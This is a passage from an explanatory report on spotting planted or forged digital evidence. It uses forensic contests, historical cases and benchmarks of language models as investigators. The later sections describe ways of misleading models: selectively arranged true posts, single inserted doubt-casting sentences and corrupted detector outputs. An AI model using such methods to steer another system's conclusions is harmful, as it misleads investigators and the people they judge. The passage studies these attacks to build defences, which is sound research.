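The researchers then gave the images to teams at a digital forensics conference as a 105-minute contest. They later changed the task from adding evidence of a website visit to removing it, and again tested students first and then conference teams.

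| What the forgers did | Who examined the copies | Forgeries recognised | Genuine copies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added website visits to a disk | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Added a connection to a memory image | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Added a connection to a memory image | Conference teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Removed website visits from a disk | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
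| Removed website visits from a disk, with clearer instructions | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Removed website visits from a disk, with clearer instructions | Conference teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

The conference results are less reliable than their size suggests. Fifteen teams entered the memory contest, but the figures cover only five. The researchers excluded the others partly because they had started late, stopped early or mostly guessed. One of the five also began guessing near the end. In the last row of the table, the teams recognised 63% of the forgeries and raised false alarms on 36% of the genuine copies, which is only moderately better than chance. A missing record may be harder to notice than a false one because it has no details that could be wrong. But the time pressure and the guessing could also explain the poor result, and the students did well on the same task.

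One of the two leading teams in the removal contest prepared by trying to rebuild the computer from the available information to learn what a genuine copy looked like. This is a practical way to address the weakness in Jones's principle. The two teams disagreed about whether a perfect forgery is possible.

About half of the copies in these experiments were forged, far more than in an ordinary investigation, and the participants were looking for forgeries. The conference teams recognized a forged memory image 82% of the time and called a genuine one forged 9% of the time, so a verdict of forgery had a likelihood ratio of about 9. If only 1% of images were forged, that verdict would raise the probability of forgery to about 9%. The same calculation with the teams' results on removed records gives less than 2%. None of the experiments included a group that didn't know tampering was possible,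 so they don't show whether thinking about deception improved anyone's judgment.

### A compiler record copied from another group

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018, a destructive program disrupted the organisers' computers. The Wi-Fi failed, and the official website went down, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer. Within days, different security companies had found ways in which it resembled the tools of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

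One similarity that looked especially strong was in the Rich header, a short, undocumented record that Microsoft's programming tools add to the programs they build. It lists the versions of the tools that produced each part, and few programmers ever look at it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's data-wiping component exactly matched one in an earlier program by Lazarus, a group that the United States government links to North Korea. Two programs can share a header by chance if the same tools built them in the same way, but an exact match is a reasonable clue to a common author.

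The Russian security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed Visual C++ 6, a set of Microsoft tools from 1998. But the code contained a reference to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998. Newer versions of the tools add such references automatically. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had built the program with newer tools and replaced its header with the one from Lazarus.

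The copied header came from a real program but didn't match the code beside it, and an investigator had to know the history of Microsoft's tools to see this. The mismatch was strong evidence of planting because ordinary accidents do not replace one program's header with another's. It removed the best reason for blaming Lazarus, but investigators needed other evidence to identify the forger. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over a series of attacks that included this one, and the British government said the Russians had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. No court has tested the charges at trial.

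### The documents on Rona Wilson's laptop

On 1 January 2018, violence broke out around a commemoration at Bhima Koregaon, a village in western India. The police later arrested activists, lawyers and academics and accused them of working with a banned Maoist party. Their case relied partly on letters from a laptop they had seized in April 2018 from Rona Wilson, an activist in Delhi. One of the letters discussed assassinating the prime minister.

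Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics company, examined a copy of the disk for Wilson's lawyers. It reported in February 2021 that an intruder had controlled the laptop for about 22 months with NetWire, a program for operating a computer remotely. According to Arsenal, the intruder had created a hidden folder and used NetWire to deliver ten incriminating documents to it. Arsenal found no sign that anyone had opened the documents or the folder on the laptop. Some of the documents were also created with a newer version of Microsoft Word than any installed there.

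These traces differ in strength. The Word version is weak evidence of planting, because a letter from somebody else would come from another computer. It mainly counts against the idea that Wilson wrote the letters on this laptop. The lack of any sign that the documents were opened is more surprising, since a person who hides documents would normally have looked at them at least once, though a record of this can disappear. NetWire shows that an intruder had the means to plant files, but malware can also infect a guilty person's computer. The most important finding is the link between NetWire and the delivery of these particular documents, which would be very hard to explain if Wilson had put them there himself.

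Arsenal later reported finding planted documents on the computers of two other defendants, Surendra Gadling and Stan Swamy. Three outside experts who reviewed the first report for *The Washington Post* considered its conclusions sound.

India's National Investigation Agency, which took over the case in 2020, disputes the findings. It said an Indian forensic laboratory had found no malware on the devices, and it objected in court that Arsenal's report was not part of the prosecution's case file. The Bombay High Court released Wilson on bail in January 2025 because he had been in custody for more than six years and the trial was unlikely to end soon. The claim that the documents were planted has detailed technical support, but neither that court nor any other had ruled on it by then.

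### Innocent causes of odd details

Many details that don't fit have nothing to do with deception. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues found it hard even to define an inconsistency for their participants, because a changed timestamp or a missing file may result from the computer's normal operation. An innocent cause usually has other effects that the investigator can look for.

| Odd detail | Possible innocent cause | What else the innocent cause predicts |
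|---|---|---|
| A server logged a reply before another machine logged the request | One clock is fast or slow | Other events on that machine are off by a similar amount |
| A log has no entries for three hours | The logging program crashed, or the log was full and overwrote old entries | The gap covers dull events as well as suspicious ones |
| A system program changed overnight | An automatic software update | The same program changed on other computers |
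| A file has a creation date later than its last change | Somebody moved the files to a new disk, which gave them new creation dates | Thousands of neighbouring files show the same pattern |
| A file carries the date 1 January 1970 | A program never filled in the date, and many systems count time from that day | Other files from the same program carry that date too |

An investigator can use likelihood ratios to compare a common oddity with a rare one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two clocks disagree in 60% of cases with planted evidence and in 30% of genuine cases. The ratio is 2, so finding the disagreement raises a 1% prior for planting to only 2%. Another oddity, such as a program header that conflicts with the program's code, appears in 20% of planted cases but only 0.1% of genuine cases. The ratio is 200, so finding it raises the same prior to 67%. The second oddity is stronger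 evidence even though most planted cases don't have it.

The breadth of the search also matters. If a genuine computer has 1,000 details that could look odd, and each has a 1% chance of doing so by accident, the investigator should expect about ten oddities. The chance of finding none is less than one in 20,000. Finding something strange is therefore almost equally probable whether or not anyone planted evidence, however strange each item seems alone. This is a particular danger for a language model, which can read thousands of log lines and comment on all of them.

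The remedy is to predict, before searching, where a forgery would leave traces. In the case of the engineer who resigned, finding the predicted administrator login on the log server would have been much stronger evidence than the strangest detail picked from a thousand.

### How language models react to odd-looking logs

In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell attacks from harmless activity in computer logs. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios. They recorded 25 on their own Windows and Linux machines by simulating attacks and ordinary work such as installing software. The other 26 come from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from DARPA, the US military's research agency. They chose five of the harmless OpTC scenarios for their difficulty, since an existing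 attack detector had raised false alarms on them.

The benchmark has four tasks. In the triage task, a model decides whether a set of logs contains an attack. In the other three, it looks for how an attacker arranged to keep access to a computer, moved from it to another machine, or copied sensitive data out. Anand and colleagues tested five models from 2025 (companies have since released stronger ones). They divided long logs into sections, usually of 400 lines, and had each model judge every section separately. The table gives the triage results.

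| Model | Own machines: attacks caught | Own machines: harmless sections flagged | OpTC: attacks caught | OpTC: harmless sections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 |

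A model could get a perfect score on the OpTC attacks by flagging sections indiscriminately, because it gets credit for an attack if it flags any of the scenario's three to seven sections. A program that flagged 80% of sections at random, roughly the rate at which the two Gemini models flagged harmless ones, would catch all five attacks about 99% of the time. A program that flagged 8% at random, GPT-5's rate on harmless sections, would catch all five about 0.5% of the time. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore real evidence that it could tell attacks from harmless activity, while the Gemini models' perfect scores mostly reflect how readily they flagged any section.

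Anand and colleagues read the explanations for 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised, to see what misled the models. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of programs, files or scheduled tasks. One harmless task was called "clear_logs" and ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat", which two models read as an attempt to destroy security records. In 17, the models used the order of events, sometimes treating a lot of activity in a short time as suspicious. Four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing the organisation, for example because somebody had turned off a system check. These were officially labelled harmless, but another security team might have wanted an alert.

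These false alarms involved genuine evidence. Administrators write scripts that delete old logs, and they tend to give the scripts obvious names. An intruder has more reason to choose an inconspicuous name. Although a name like "clear_logs" sounds incriminating, its likelihood ratio may therefore be close to 1. An intruder could also give a file an alarming name to draw a model towards an innocent account. AuditBench includes neither attacks designed to mislead language models nor questions about whether anyone planted the logs, so this danger is an inference from the false alarms.

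Anand and colleagues also tried counting "medium" suspicion as an alarm, where previously they had counted only "high". For most models, this added false alarms but caught about the same number of attacks.

More specific instructions worked better on some tasks. The researchers added descriptions of what attackers do and, for the task about stolen data, told the models to disregard temporary and system-generated files. False alarms fell on the tasks about stolen data and continued access, often with no drop in the number of attacks detected. In triage, the new instructions helped Llama 4 Maverick but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly worse. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other logs, because the researchers revised the instructions after looking at false alarms from the same benchmark.

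Comparing models may also help. On the compact version of the logs, 350 of the false alarms each came from only one or two models, while 19 came from four or more. An investigator who required several models to agree would avoid most of those 350, though the models could still make the same mistake about what a normal file name looks like.

### Asking a model to detect a false flag

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested eight general language models and seven specially trained in security. The tests covered many tasks in threat intelligence, the study of who attacks computer systems and how. In one task, with about 900 items, a model had to decide whether a clue was intentionally misleading, such as text planted in a program to imitate another group's tools. The answer form had space for the likelihood of a false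 flag and the signs for and against it, so the task measured how well a model judges a deception hypothesis that somebody else has raised.

Meng and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of false flags that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.68. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.50. The security models ranged from 0.29 to 0.58, so their specialized training gave no clear advantage.

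An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were false flags. If half were, a program that labelled every item a false flag would score 0.67 and beat 13 of the 15 models. If only a fifth were, the same program would score 0.33, and most of the models would look much better by comparison. F1 also gives no credit for recognising a genuine clue as genuine, so it can't separate a model that discriminates well from one that is just quick to label clues as false flags.

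The researchers then tried a consistency check. They changed details that they thought should not affect the answer, such as dates or the victim's industry, and combined the model's answers to the different versions. Scores on the false-flag task rose by 0.07 to 0.12, bringing GPT-5 to about 0.77. They interpret this as evidence that models had been relying on superficial associations. The gain is encouraging, but the method needs care when the question is whether somebody forged a record. In the memory experiment, a mismatch between two times exposed a forger, and a check that treats times as irrelevant could discard that clue.

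## Weighing evidence that seems too convenient

When a search for incongruities finds nothing because every record fits the same story, investigators may suspect that the evidence is too good to be true. This suspicion makes sense only if real culprits usually leave a patchier trail than forgers do. A short calculation shows how much patchier that trail has to be.

### How many agreeing traces are too many

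Suppose an investigator lists in advance n traces that a guilty person might leave, and all of them turn up. Let s be the chance that any one trace appears in a staged trail, and r the chance that it appears in a genuine one. If the traces are independent, so that finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another, each trace multiplies the odds of staging by s/r:

odds of staging = prior odds × (s/r)^n

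In the case of the engineer who resigned, the traces might include a list of the stolen files on his laptop, a web search for a competitor's address and a record of a memory stick plugged in that afternoon. To keep the calculation simple, we ignore ordinary malware and start with odds of 1 to 99 that an intruder framed him. A forger who wants him blamed would plant nearly all of the traces, so we set s to 0.95.

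| Chance of each trace in a genuine trail (r) | s/r | Agreeing traces that make staging as likely as not | Probability of staging after 10 agreeing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.17 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1.90 | about 7 | 86% |
| 70% | 1.36 | about 15 | 18% |
| 90% | 1.06 | about 85 | 2% |
| 95% | 1.00 | no number is enough | 1% |

Evidence that seems too convenient suggests staging only when genuine trails usually have gaps. A working file server logs nearly every login and every opened file, so an employee who really stole files would also leave a complete set of those records. But many thieves never write to a competitor or search for the price of what they stole. An investigator who finds every optional trace like these has more reason to suspect staging.

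The investigator also has to count missing traces. Each one multiplies the odds by (1 − s)/(1 − r). When r is 0.7, this is 1/6, so one missing trace cancels out about six that agree. A forger who knows this can leave a few traces out. As s falls towards r, the staged trail becomes as incomplete as a genuine one and the calculation no longer helps, so it works best against forgers who leave too many traces.

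### Traces that come in groups

The figure of 15 traces assumes that they are independent, which is rarely true on a computer. Opening one file, for example, may add lines to several logs. If 15 traces come from three actions, and each action always leaves the same five records, the investigator has only three independent traces. With r at 0.7, the probability of staging is then about 2.5% rather than 50%.

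The culprit's habits can also make the traces correlated. Suppose half of all guilty employees are careless and leave each trace 95% of the time, while the other half are careful and leave each one 45% of the time. The average is still 70%. But a guilty engineer who left all 15 traces was almost certainly careless, and careless culprits leave trails as complete as a forger's. The probability of staging comes to 2%, and more agreeing traces can't raise it, because under these assumptions they can at most double the prior odds.

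Not knowing r has a similar effect. An investigator who thinks r is equally likely to be 50% or 90% would put the probability of staging at about 4% after 15 agreeing traces. "Too good to be true" is therefore usually a weaker argument than the simple formula suggests.

### Witnesses who all pick the same man

Evidence can also agree because a single hidden fault affects all of it. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how such a fault affects an identity parade, where a suspect stands among other people and each witness picks out the culprit if they see them there.

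Gunn and colleagues took their error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes. Witnesses failed to pick the real culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of them still picked somebody, so each witness has about a 13% chance of picking an innocent suspect in a parade of six. Gunn and colleagues then assumed that a few parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the staff steer witnesses towards him. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. The table uses their figures and starts from a 50% probability of guilt.

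| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Guilt, if no parade is biased | Guilt, if 1 parade in 10,000 is biased | Guilt, if 1 parade in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 59% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 90% | 52% |

If one identity parade in 100 is biased, confidence that the suspect is guilty peaks when three witnesses agree, and never reaches 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are less convincing than three. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so all ten would pick a guilty suspect in only about one in 700 fair parades, compared with about 35% of biased ones.

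Confidence falls only towards the prior of 50%, because witnesses at a biased parade are as likely to identify an innocent suspect as a guilty one. Their testimony is therefore no evidence either way. In the engineer's case, the probability of guilt can fall further, towards zero, because intruders mostly frame innocent people.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted a defendant if all of them voted to convict. Gunn and colleagues borrowed error rates from research on modern juries and assumed that each judge in a biased trial votes to convict 95% of the time. If one trial in 100 is biased, the probability of guilt is 59% when all 23 judges vote to convict and 79% when 22 do. The single dissent raises the probability because it makes bias less likely, since dissent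 is more common in a fair trial. The calculation treats the votes as independent, although the judges would have talked to each other, and Gunn and colleagues don't claim that the exact numbers are right.

The numbers for the parade are uncertain too. The 90% is an assumption, and a real parade can be slightly biased, or biased for only some witnesses. A fourth witness agreeing with the first three is not a good reason to throw out a case. But the chance of a shared fault limits how much confidence agreement can give, and that limit may be lower than people expect.

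### The Oslo Report

In November 1939, the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering German military secrets. After the BBC changed the opening words of a German-language broadcast, as the letter had asked, a parcel arrived with an electronic tube for an experimental fuse and a seven-page typed report. The Admiralty thought the report was too good to be true. It described two kinds of radar, large rockets, glider bombs and a secret research station at Peenemünde.

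R. V. Jones took the Oslo Report seriously, but he recalled in a 1947 lecture, which appears in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, that many people had called it a German plant because no one man could have known so much. One man, Hans Ferdinand Mayer, had in fact written it. He headed a research laboratory at Siemens. Sterrenburg points out in *The Oslo Report 1939* that large electronics companies worked for the German army, navy and air force, so a few senior scientists had an overview of projects for all three. A German intelligence officer would have struggled to collect the same material, because the services kept secrets from one another. The doubters should have considered how likely a plant was to contain such wide knowledge, as well as how likely an ordinary informant was to have it.

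The report also had glaring errors. It put production of the Ju 88 bomber at probably 5,000 a month, when the German air force had fewer than 50. It called Germany's first aircraft carrier *Franken*, although the Germans had launched the ship in front of photographers in December 1938 with *Graf Zeppelin* on its hull. Sterrenburg thinks these errors gave the doubters a good case. They were certainly a reason to check every claim separately, but a weaker reason to suspect a plant. He says himself that a plant has to contain facts the enemy can check and find true, so a deceiver is unlikely to have put, near the top of the first page, a wrong name that one telephone call could expose.

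Planted information also has to do little harm to the side that sends it. The Oslo Report revealed that German radar had detected British bombers 120 kilometres from the coast, and it explained how to jam the equipment. Sterrenburg concludes that this rules out deception. That is slightly too strong, because a government may reveal a weapon to frighten an enemy. In 1940 Jones considered whether the Germans wanted to persuade Britain that their radar was as good as Britain's. But instructions for jamming the radar would have served no purpose in such a bluff.

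Sterrenburg judges that the distrust did Britain little harm. The British couldn't jam most of these weapons until they knew the radio frequencies, so if they had fully believed the report, they would mainly have learned what to watch for. Jones's experience suggests that the harm could have been greater. He trusted what the report said about a radio method for measuring a bomber's distance from its base. With that and a lucky guess or two, he worked out a German bombing aid called the Y Apparatus several months before its main use, and the British jammed it the first time the Germans relied on it to mark targets. If Jones had agreed with the doubters, Britain might have lost that warning.

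### The Cambridge spies

Soviet intelligence nearly rejected some of its best sources for similar reasons. Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross studied at Cambridge and then spied for Moscow from inside the British government. MI5's *The Soviet threat between the wars* calls them possibly the most capable group of foreign agents Soviet intelligence ever recruited.

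Moscow worried that its Cambridge spies might be working for the British, according to a review of three books about them in The New York Review of Books. British intelligence had given sensitive work to men with known communist pasts. Philby had got into a wartime sabotage agency through a chance meeting with a journalist, and found Burgess already working there. The agency then told him, a newcomer, to set up its training school. He later moved with suspicious ease to the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's main espionage service, where he ran the section dealing with Russia. When Moscow asked him for a list of British spies in the Soviet Union, he replied that there were none, and headquarters took this as proof that he was working for the British.

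Each of these facts had an ordinary explanation. Dozens of people joined British intelligence through acquaintances after France fell in 1940. A deputy head of SIS knew that Philby had been a communist, but he asked Philby's father, an old Cambridge contemporary, who put it down to youthful folly. Moscow overestimated British efficiency, so it mistook carelessness for a plan and, in terms of the formula, set r far too low.

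It may also have counted related facts as separate coincidences. The five came from the same university and moved in a small social elite. If the British were willing to overlook one man's student politics, it was less surprising that they overlooked another's.

Moscow made Philby write out his life story repeatedly, hoping to catch him in a contradiction, while he was already working long hours to supply it with secrets. Its officer in London spent hours defending Philby and the four other agents. One investigator at headquarters concluded in a dossier that all five were double agents, and another reportedly recommended killing them. Moscow eventually cleared them. It is harder to establish how much true information Moscow ignored in the meantime because it distrusted the senders.

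The stronger argument for trusting the five was how much real intelligence a deceiver would have had to give away. According to another article in The New York Review of Books, they passed on thousands of highly sensitive military documents. Britain might have sacrificed some real secrets to make a deception believable, but that explanation became less plausible with each further document.

People remember the Cambridge spies and the Oslo Report partly because those who distrusted their information were wrong, so the two cases can't show how often convenient evidence is genuine.

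### Deceiving with true records

Suppose the engineer wrote 40 emails about his job in his last year. Four complain bitterly about the company and 36 are friendly. An intruder deletes the friendly emails from his laptop and leaves the other four. An investigator who examines the remaining emails for signs of forgery will find none, because the engineer wrote them.

The deletions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a resentful employee complains in half of his emails about work, and a contented one in a tenth. Four complaints in four emails favour resentment by 625 to 1, but four in 40 favour contentment by about 2.5 million to 1. Both figures are exaggerated because they treat a person's emails as independent of each other.

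So the investigator has to ask why these records are the ones available, including how many emails the engineer sent and who could have removed some of them. If most people's correspondence is a mix of friendly and angry emails, the absence of friendly ones may itself be a warning sign. But evidence can also be one-sided without any deception. A search of the laptop for angry words will return the same four emails even when the other 36 are still there.

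### Language models misled by true evidence

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that language models are vulnerable to this kind of deception. Both tested how models draw conclusions from individually true statements, a step that investigations depend on, though neither used an incident investigation.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) started from 1,090 rumours about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. For each rumour, they had language models select truthful material and arrange it into a series of social media posts that hinted at the rumour without stating it as fact. Another model read the posts and reported what it thought had happened. The researchers showed it the rumour only after it had answered, then asked whether the posts supported it. They tested 14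 models, with five runs for each rumour.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Proprietary models accepted them 74.4% of the time on average, and models that anyone can download did so 70.3% of the time. In one example, the posts described a police officer at the start of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, though no post gave the order of the deaths. On the rumours about that attack, the full procedure for arranging the posts succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt.

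These rates measure how often models went beyond the evidence, not how often they believed something false, since a rumour can turn out to be true. Some of the inferences were also reasonable. For example, one set of posts reported that an airliner's radar signal had been lost and then gave a time, which the model took to be when the signal disappeared. Most people would probably have read the posts the same way.

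Hu, He and colleagues also found that removing the most influential post weakened a model's belief more than removing a post at random. But the models responded similarly in artificial cases they built where the evidence really did support the conclusion. An investigator therefore can't identify misleading evidence by how strongly it sways the model.

It did help to have a separate program check whether any single post directly supported the claim and give the model the result. In four models, this raised the accuracy of decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Most of the claims in that test concerned a single fact, such as a number or a name, which one post could settle. The check may suit incident investigations less well, because a log rarely records who was behind a theft, and an investigator has to combine several records to work it out.

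The other experiment added one sentence and left the original evidence unchanged. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 1,000 medical questions with research summaries and 1,000 code samples that might contain a security flaw. When a model answered correctly, an attacking model wrote sentences that drew on the source and cast doubt on a step in the reasoning, without stating a different answer. In one case, a note correctly described a memory operation as safe. The flaw was elsewhere in the code, but the model changed its verdict from vulnerable to safe with 98% confidence.

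The attacker could try up to ten sentences, one at a time, and succeeded if any of them changed the answer. It overturned an average of 54.9% of correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% from downloadable ones. The second figure overstates the danger, because the downloadable models initially judged only 54.4% of the code samples correctly. Half of the samples had a flaw, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. A model that guesses will probably change its answer at least once in ten attempts, whatever sentence is added.

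The results for stronger models are more informative, particularly in tests where the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing how the model reacted. In those tests, GPT-5.6-terra, which had the best medical score before the attack, lost 26.8% of its correct medical answers and 20.5% of its correct answers about code. Language models that checked the added sentences found invented facts in 3% to 12% of them, depending on the task and selection method. When these checkers tried to pick out the added sentence from the rest of the evidence, they succeeded less than 9% of the time.

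Consulting more models was a poor defence in both experiments. Hu, He and colleagues had five copies of a model read the same posts, then either took a majority vote or gave the five reports and the posts to another model to judge. Acceptance of the rumours stayed above 50% with either method. Hu, Sun and colleagues began a test with half of the answers wrong, and a debate between models raised the error rate to 59.5%. Agreement between models that read the same misleading evidence adds little, as does agreement between witnesses who viewed the same biased identity parade.

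## Checking the evidence against records the deceiver could not alter

An investigator who suspects that an intruder forged a log needs an independent channel, which is a source of evidence that the suspected deceiver could not have altered. Searching the log for incongruities may expose a careless forger. But if the investigator finds none, the log is about as probable under the deception hypothesis as under its rivals, and rereading it leaves the likelihood ratio close to 1.

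Investigators who go straight from suspicion to a verdict can also accuse someone over an ordinary fault. Casey's lecture slides, *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (2025), give the example of an unqualified statement that a user had backdated a computer. Windows can give a new file an old creation date if a program deletes a file and quickly saves another under the same name. Casey notes that there was no trace of a deliberate act by the user. He has investigators search for what they would expect to find under each explanation before they judge how strong the evidence is.

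### Who could write to each record

The British Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, for theft and false accounting, using figures from an accounting system called Horizon. *The case for Zero Trust Digital Forensics* (Neale, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an example of misplaced trust in digital records. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

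To use the manipulability checklist, an investigator has to determine whether somebody could have changed a record. A map of write access shows this for every important record and every suspect. It should cover adding false entries and preventing new ones as well as changing old ones. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, point out that an intruder deletes a record after the act but has to turn off the recording before it. If turning it off leaves no trace, the only remaining sign may be an unusually low number of records, which an investigator can notice only by knowing the usual number.

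The table maps the case of the engineer who resigned, with the intruder from the planted-traces hypothesis.

| Record | Could the engineer change it? | Could the intruder change it? | Could the intruder add false entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and history on the engineer's laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The file server's own log | No | Yes | Yes |
| The log server's copy of that log | No | No | Yes, because the file server sends the entries |
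| The remote-access log | No | No | Only by logging in with the engineer's password |
| The gateway's traffic records | No | No | Only by sending real traffic |

Whether a channel is independent depends on the suspect. The file server's log is independent of the engineer but not of the intruder, so it would be good evidence if the only question were whether the engineer was lying.

A copy on another machine is not always independent either. The log server stores whatever the file server sends, so the intruder can send it false entries but can't take back entries that have already arrived. The record of the intruder's first administrator login is therefore particularly valuable, because the file server probably sent it before the intruder had the rights to stop it. An intruder who broke in through a software flaw might never have created a login record, so the lack of one doesn't rule out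 planted evidence. If the intruder logged in remotely with the engineer's password, the record would correctly show that the engineer's account was used but wrongly suggest that the engineer was using it.

For records on a single computer, Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, propose rating each one from 1 (little concern about tampering) to 3 (high concern) on seven factors:

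- whether the user can see the record
- whether the user has permission to change it
- whether the computer has software that could edit it
- whether there are traces of somebody using that software
- whether the record is encrypted
- how hard its file format is to edit by hand
- how regularly it is organised, which affects how easily a program could alter many entries

The ratings can't be added into a total, because a 3 on one factor isn't equivalent to a 3 on another. They help most when two records conflict. For example, Windows keeps more than one creation date for each file, and timestomp, a tool for faking dates, changes one of them but not another. If an investigator finds traces of timestomp and the two dates differ, the date the tool can't change is more reliable.

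How hard a record is to alter also depends on the setting. Windows keeps a plain text log of newly connected devices, which the owner of a home computer can edit in Notepad. On a company computer, an employee without administrator rights would find this much harder. But an intruder who has gained those rights can edit the log as easily as the home owner can, and Vanini and colleagues say that their simple ratings need more detail for highly skilled attackers. Their examples also leave out records held elsewhere on the network, which are the most useful in the engineer's case.

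Several records count as one source if the same person could have written them all. Casey's C-Scale for digital evidence runs from C0, for evidence that contradicts known facts, to C6, for evidence that is tamper-proof and extremely consistent. A single source that is easy to alter gets C2, and evidence needs several independent sources to reach C4. The laptop and the file server's log therefore count as one source against the engineer. Reading one file with two forensic programs can reveal a fault in one of the programs, but if the file is forged, both will show the same forged content.

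Neale, Kennedy and colleagues want investigators to treat each part of an investigation as unreliable until they have verified it. Taken literally, this rule would make verification endless, because each check relies on another record. Investigators can stop when any deception they have not ruled out would require so much access that its prior probability is very low.

### Choosing the check that separates the hypotheses

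A good check is one whose likely results differ sharply between the hypotheses. After the first five records, the probabilities in the engineer's case were 64% for the employee, 19% for ordinary malware and 17% for planted traces. Suppose the investigator can now make any of three checks. The percentages under each hypothesis are again invented, and the last two columns show how each result would change the 17% for planted traces.

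| Check and possible finding | Employee | Ordinary malware | Planted traces | Planted traces if found | Planted traces if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop's browser history shows visits to a competitor's site | 40% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 16% |
| The file server still holds a remote-control program | 2% | 50% | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| A backup of the laptop from six o'clock that evening contains the list of copied files | 95% | 95% | 20% | 4% | 77% |

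The intruder could have written the browser history, so either result from checking it would do little to show whether the list was planted. The evening backup is a better test because it should contain the list if the list was really there in the afternoon, but not if the intruder planted it after copying the files that night and backdated it.

This assumes the intruder could not reach the backup server. The investigator should also confirm that the backup contains other files from that afternoon, since a failed backup would look the same as a forged list. Because this intruder reads the company's email, the investigator should request the backup by telephone. The Americans' message about Midway's water supply was a similar check.

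A language model might not make such a check even when the records are available. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 370 investigations built from reconstructed attacks. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could establish, and the sources they cited supported only 25.0%. When the models had only the logs from individual computers, overall coverage fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5% of the actions they had previously covered lost adequate support, even though the remaining logs contained enough evidence. Requiring a particular check is therefore safer than giving the model more logs and hoping that it compares them.

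### A model with four detectors

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested how much an independent channel helps a language model whose other sources may be false. The experiment used laboratory network traffic from 2017, divided into flows, which are summaries of single connections between two computers, with measurements such as duration. Each flow belonged to one of six families: harmless traffic, two kinds of denial-of-service attack, port scans, password guessing and traffic from hijacked computers.

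Four detectors examined each flow. Two were machine-learning classifiers that named the right family more than 99.99% of the time. The third, a simpler set of rules, was right 99.3% of the time. The fourth only separated normal from abnormal traffic, with 81% accuracy. A language model then read a table of the detectors' answers and stated confidence. It either named a family or abstained, which passed the flow to a human analyst. The main language models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download.

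Zhang replaced the answers of up to three detectors with the same wrong answer, which labeled attacks as harmless traffic and harmless traffic as a randomly chosen attack. The false answers contained no instructions to the model, so they resembled planted evidence more than prompt injection. In the main tests, their stated confidence matched what the detector reports when it is right, so confidence could not be used to identify them.

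Zhang's method, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification (CAV), begins by measuring how far the detectors disagree, ignoring their stated confidence:

conflict = 1 − (largest number of detectors whose answers fit one family) / 4

It then compares the flow's own measurements with up to 20,000 known flows from each family. The corruption changes only the detectors' answers, so this comparison is an independent channel. Each family gets a trust score:

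trust = distance to the nearest known flow of any other family / distance to the nearest known flow of this family

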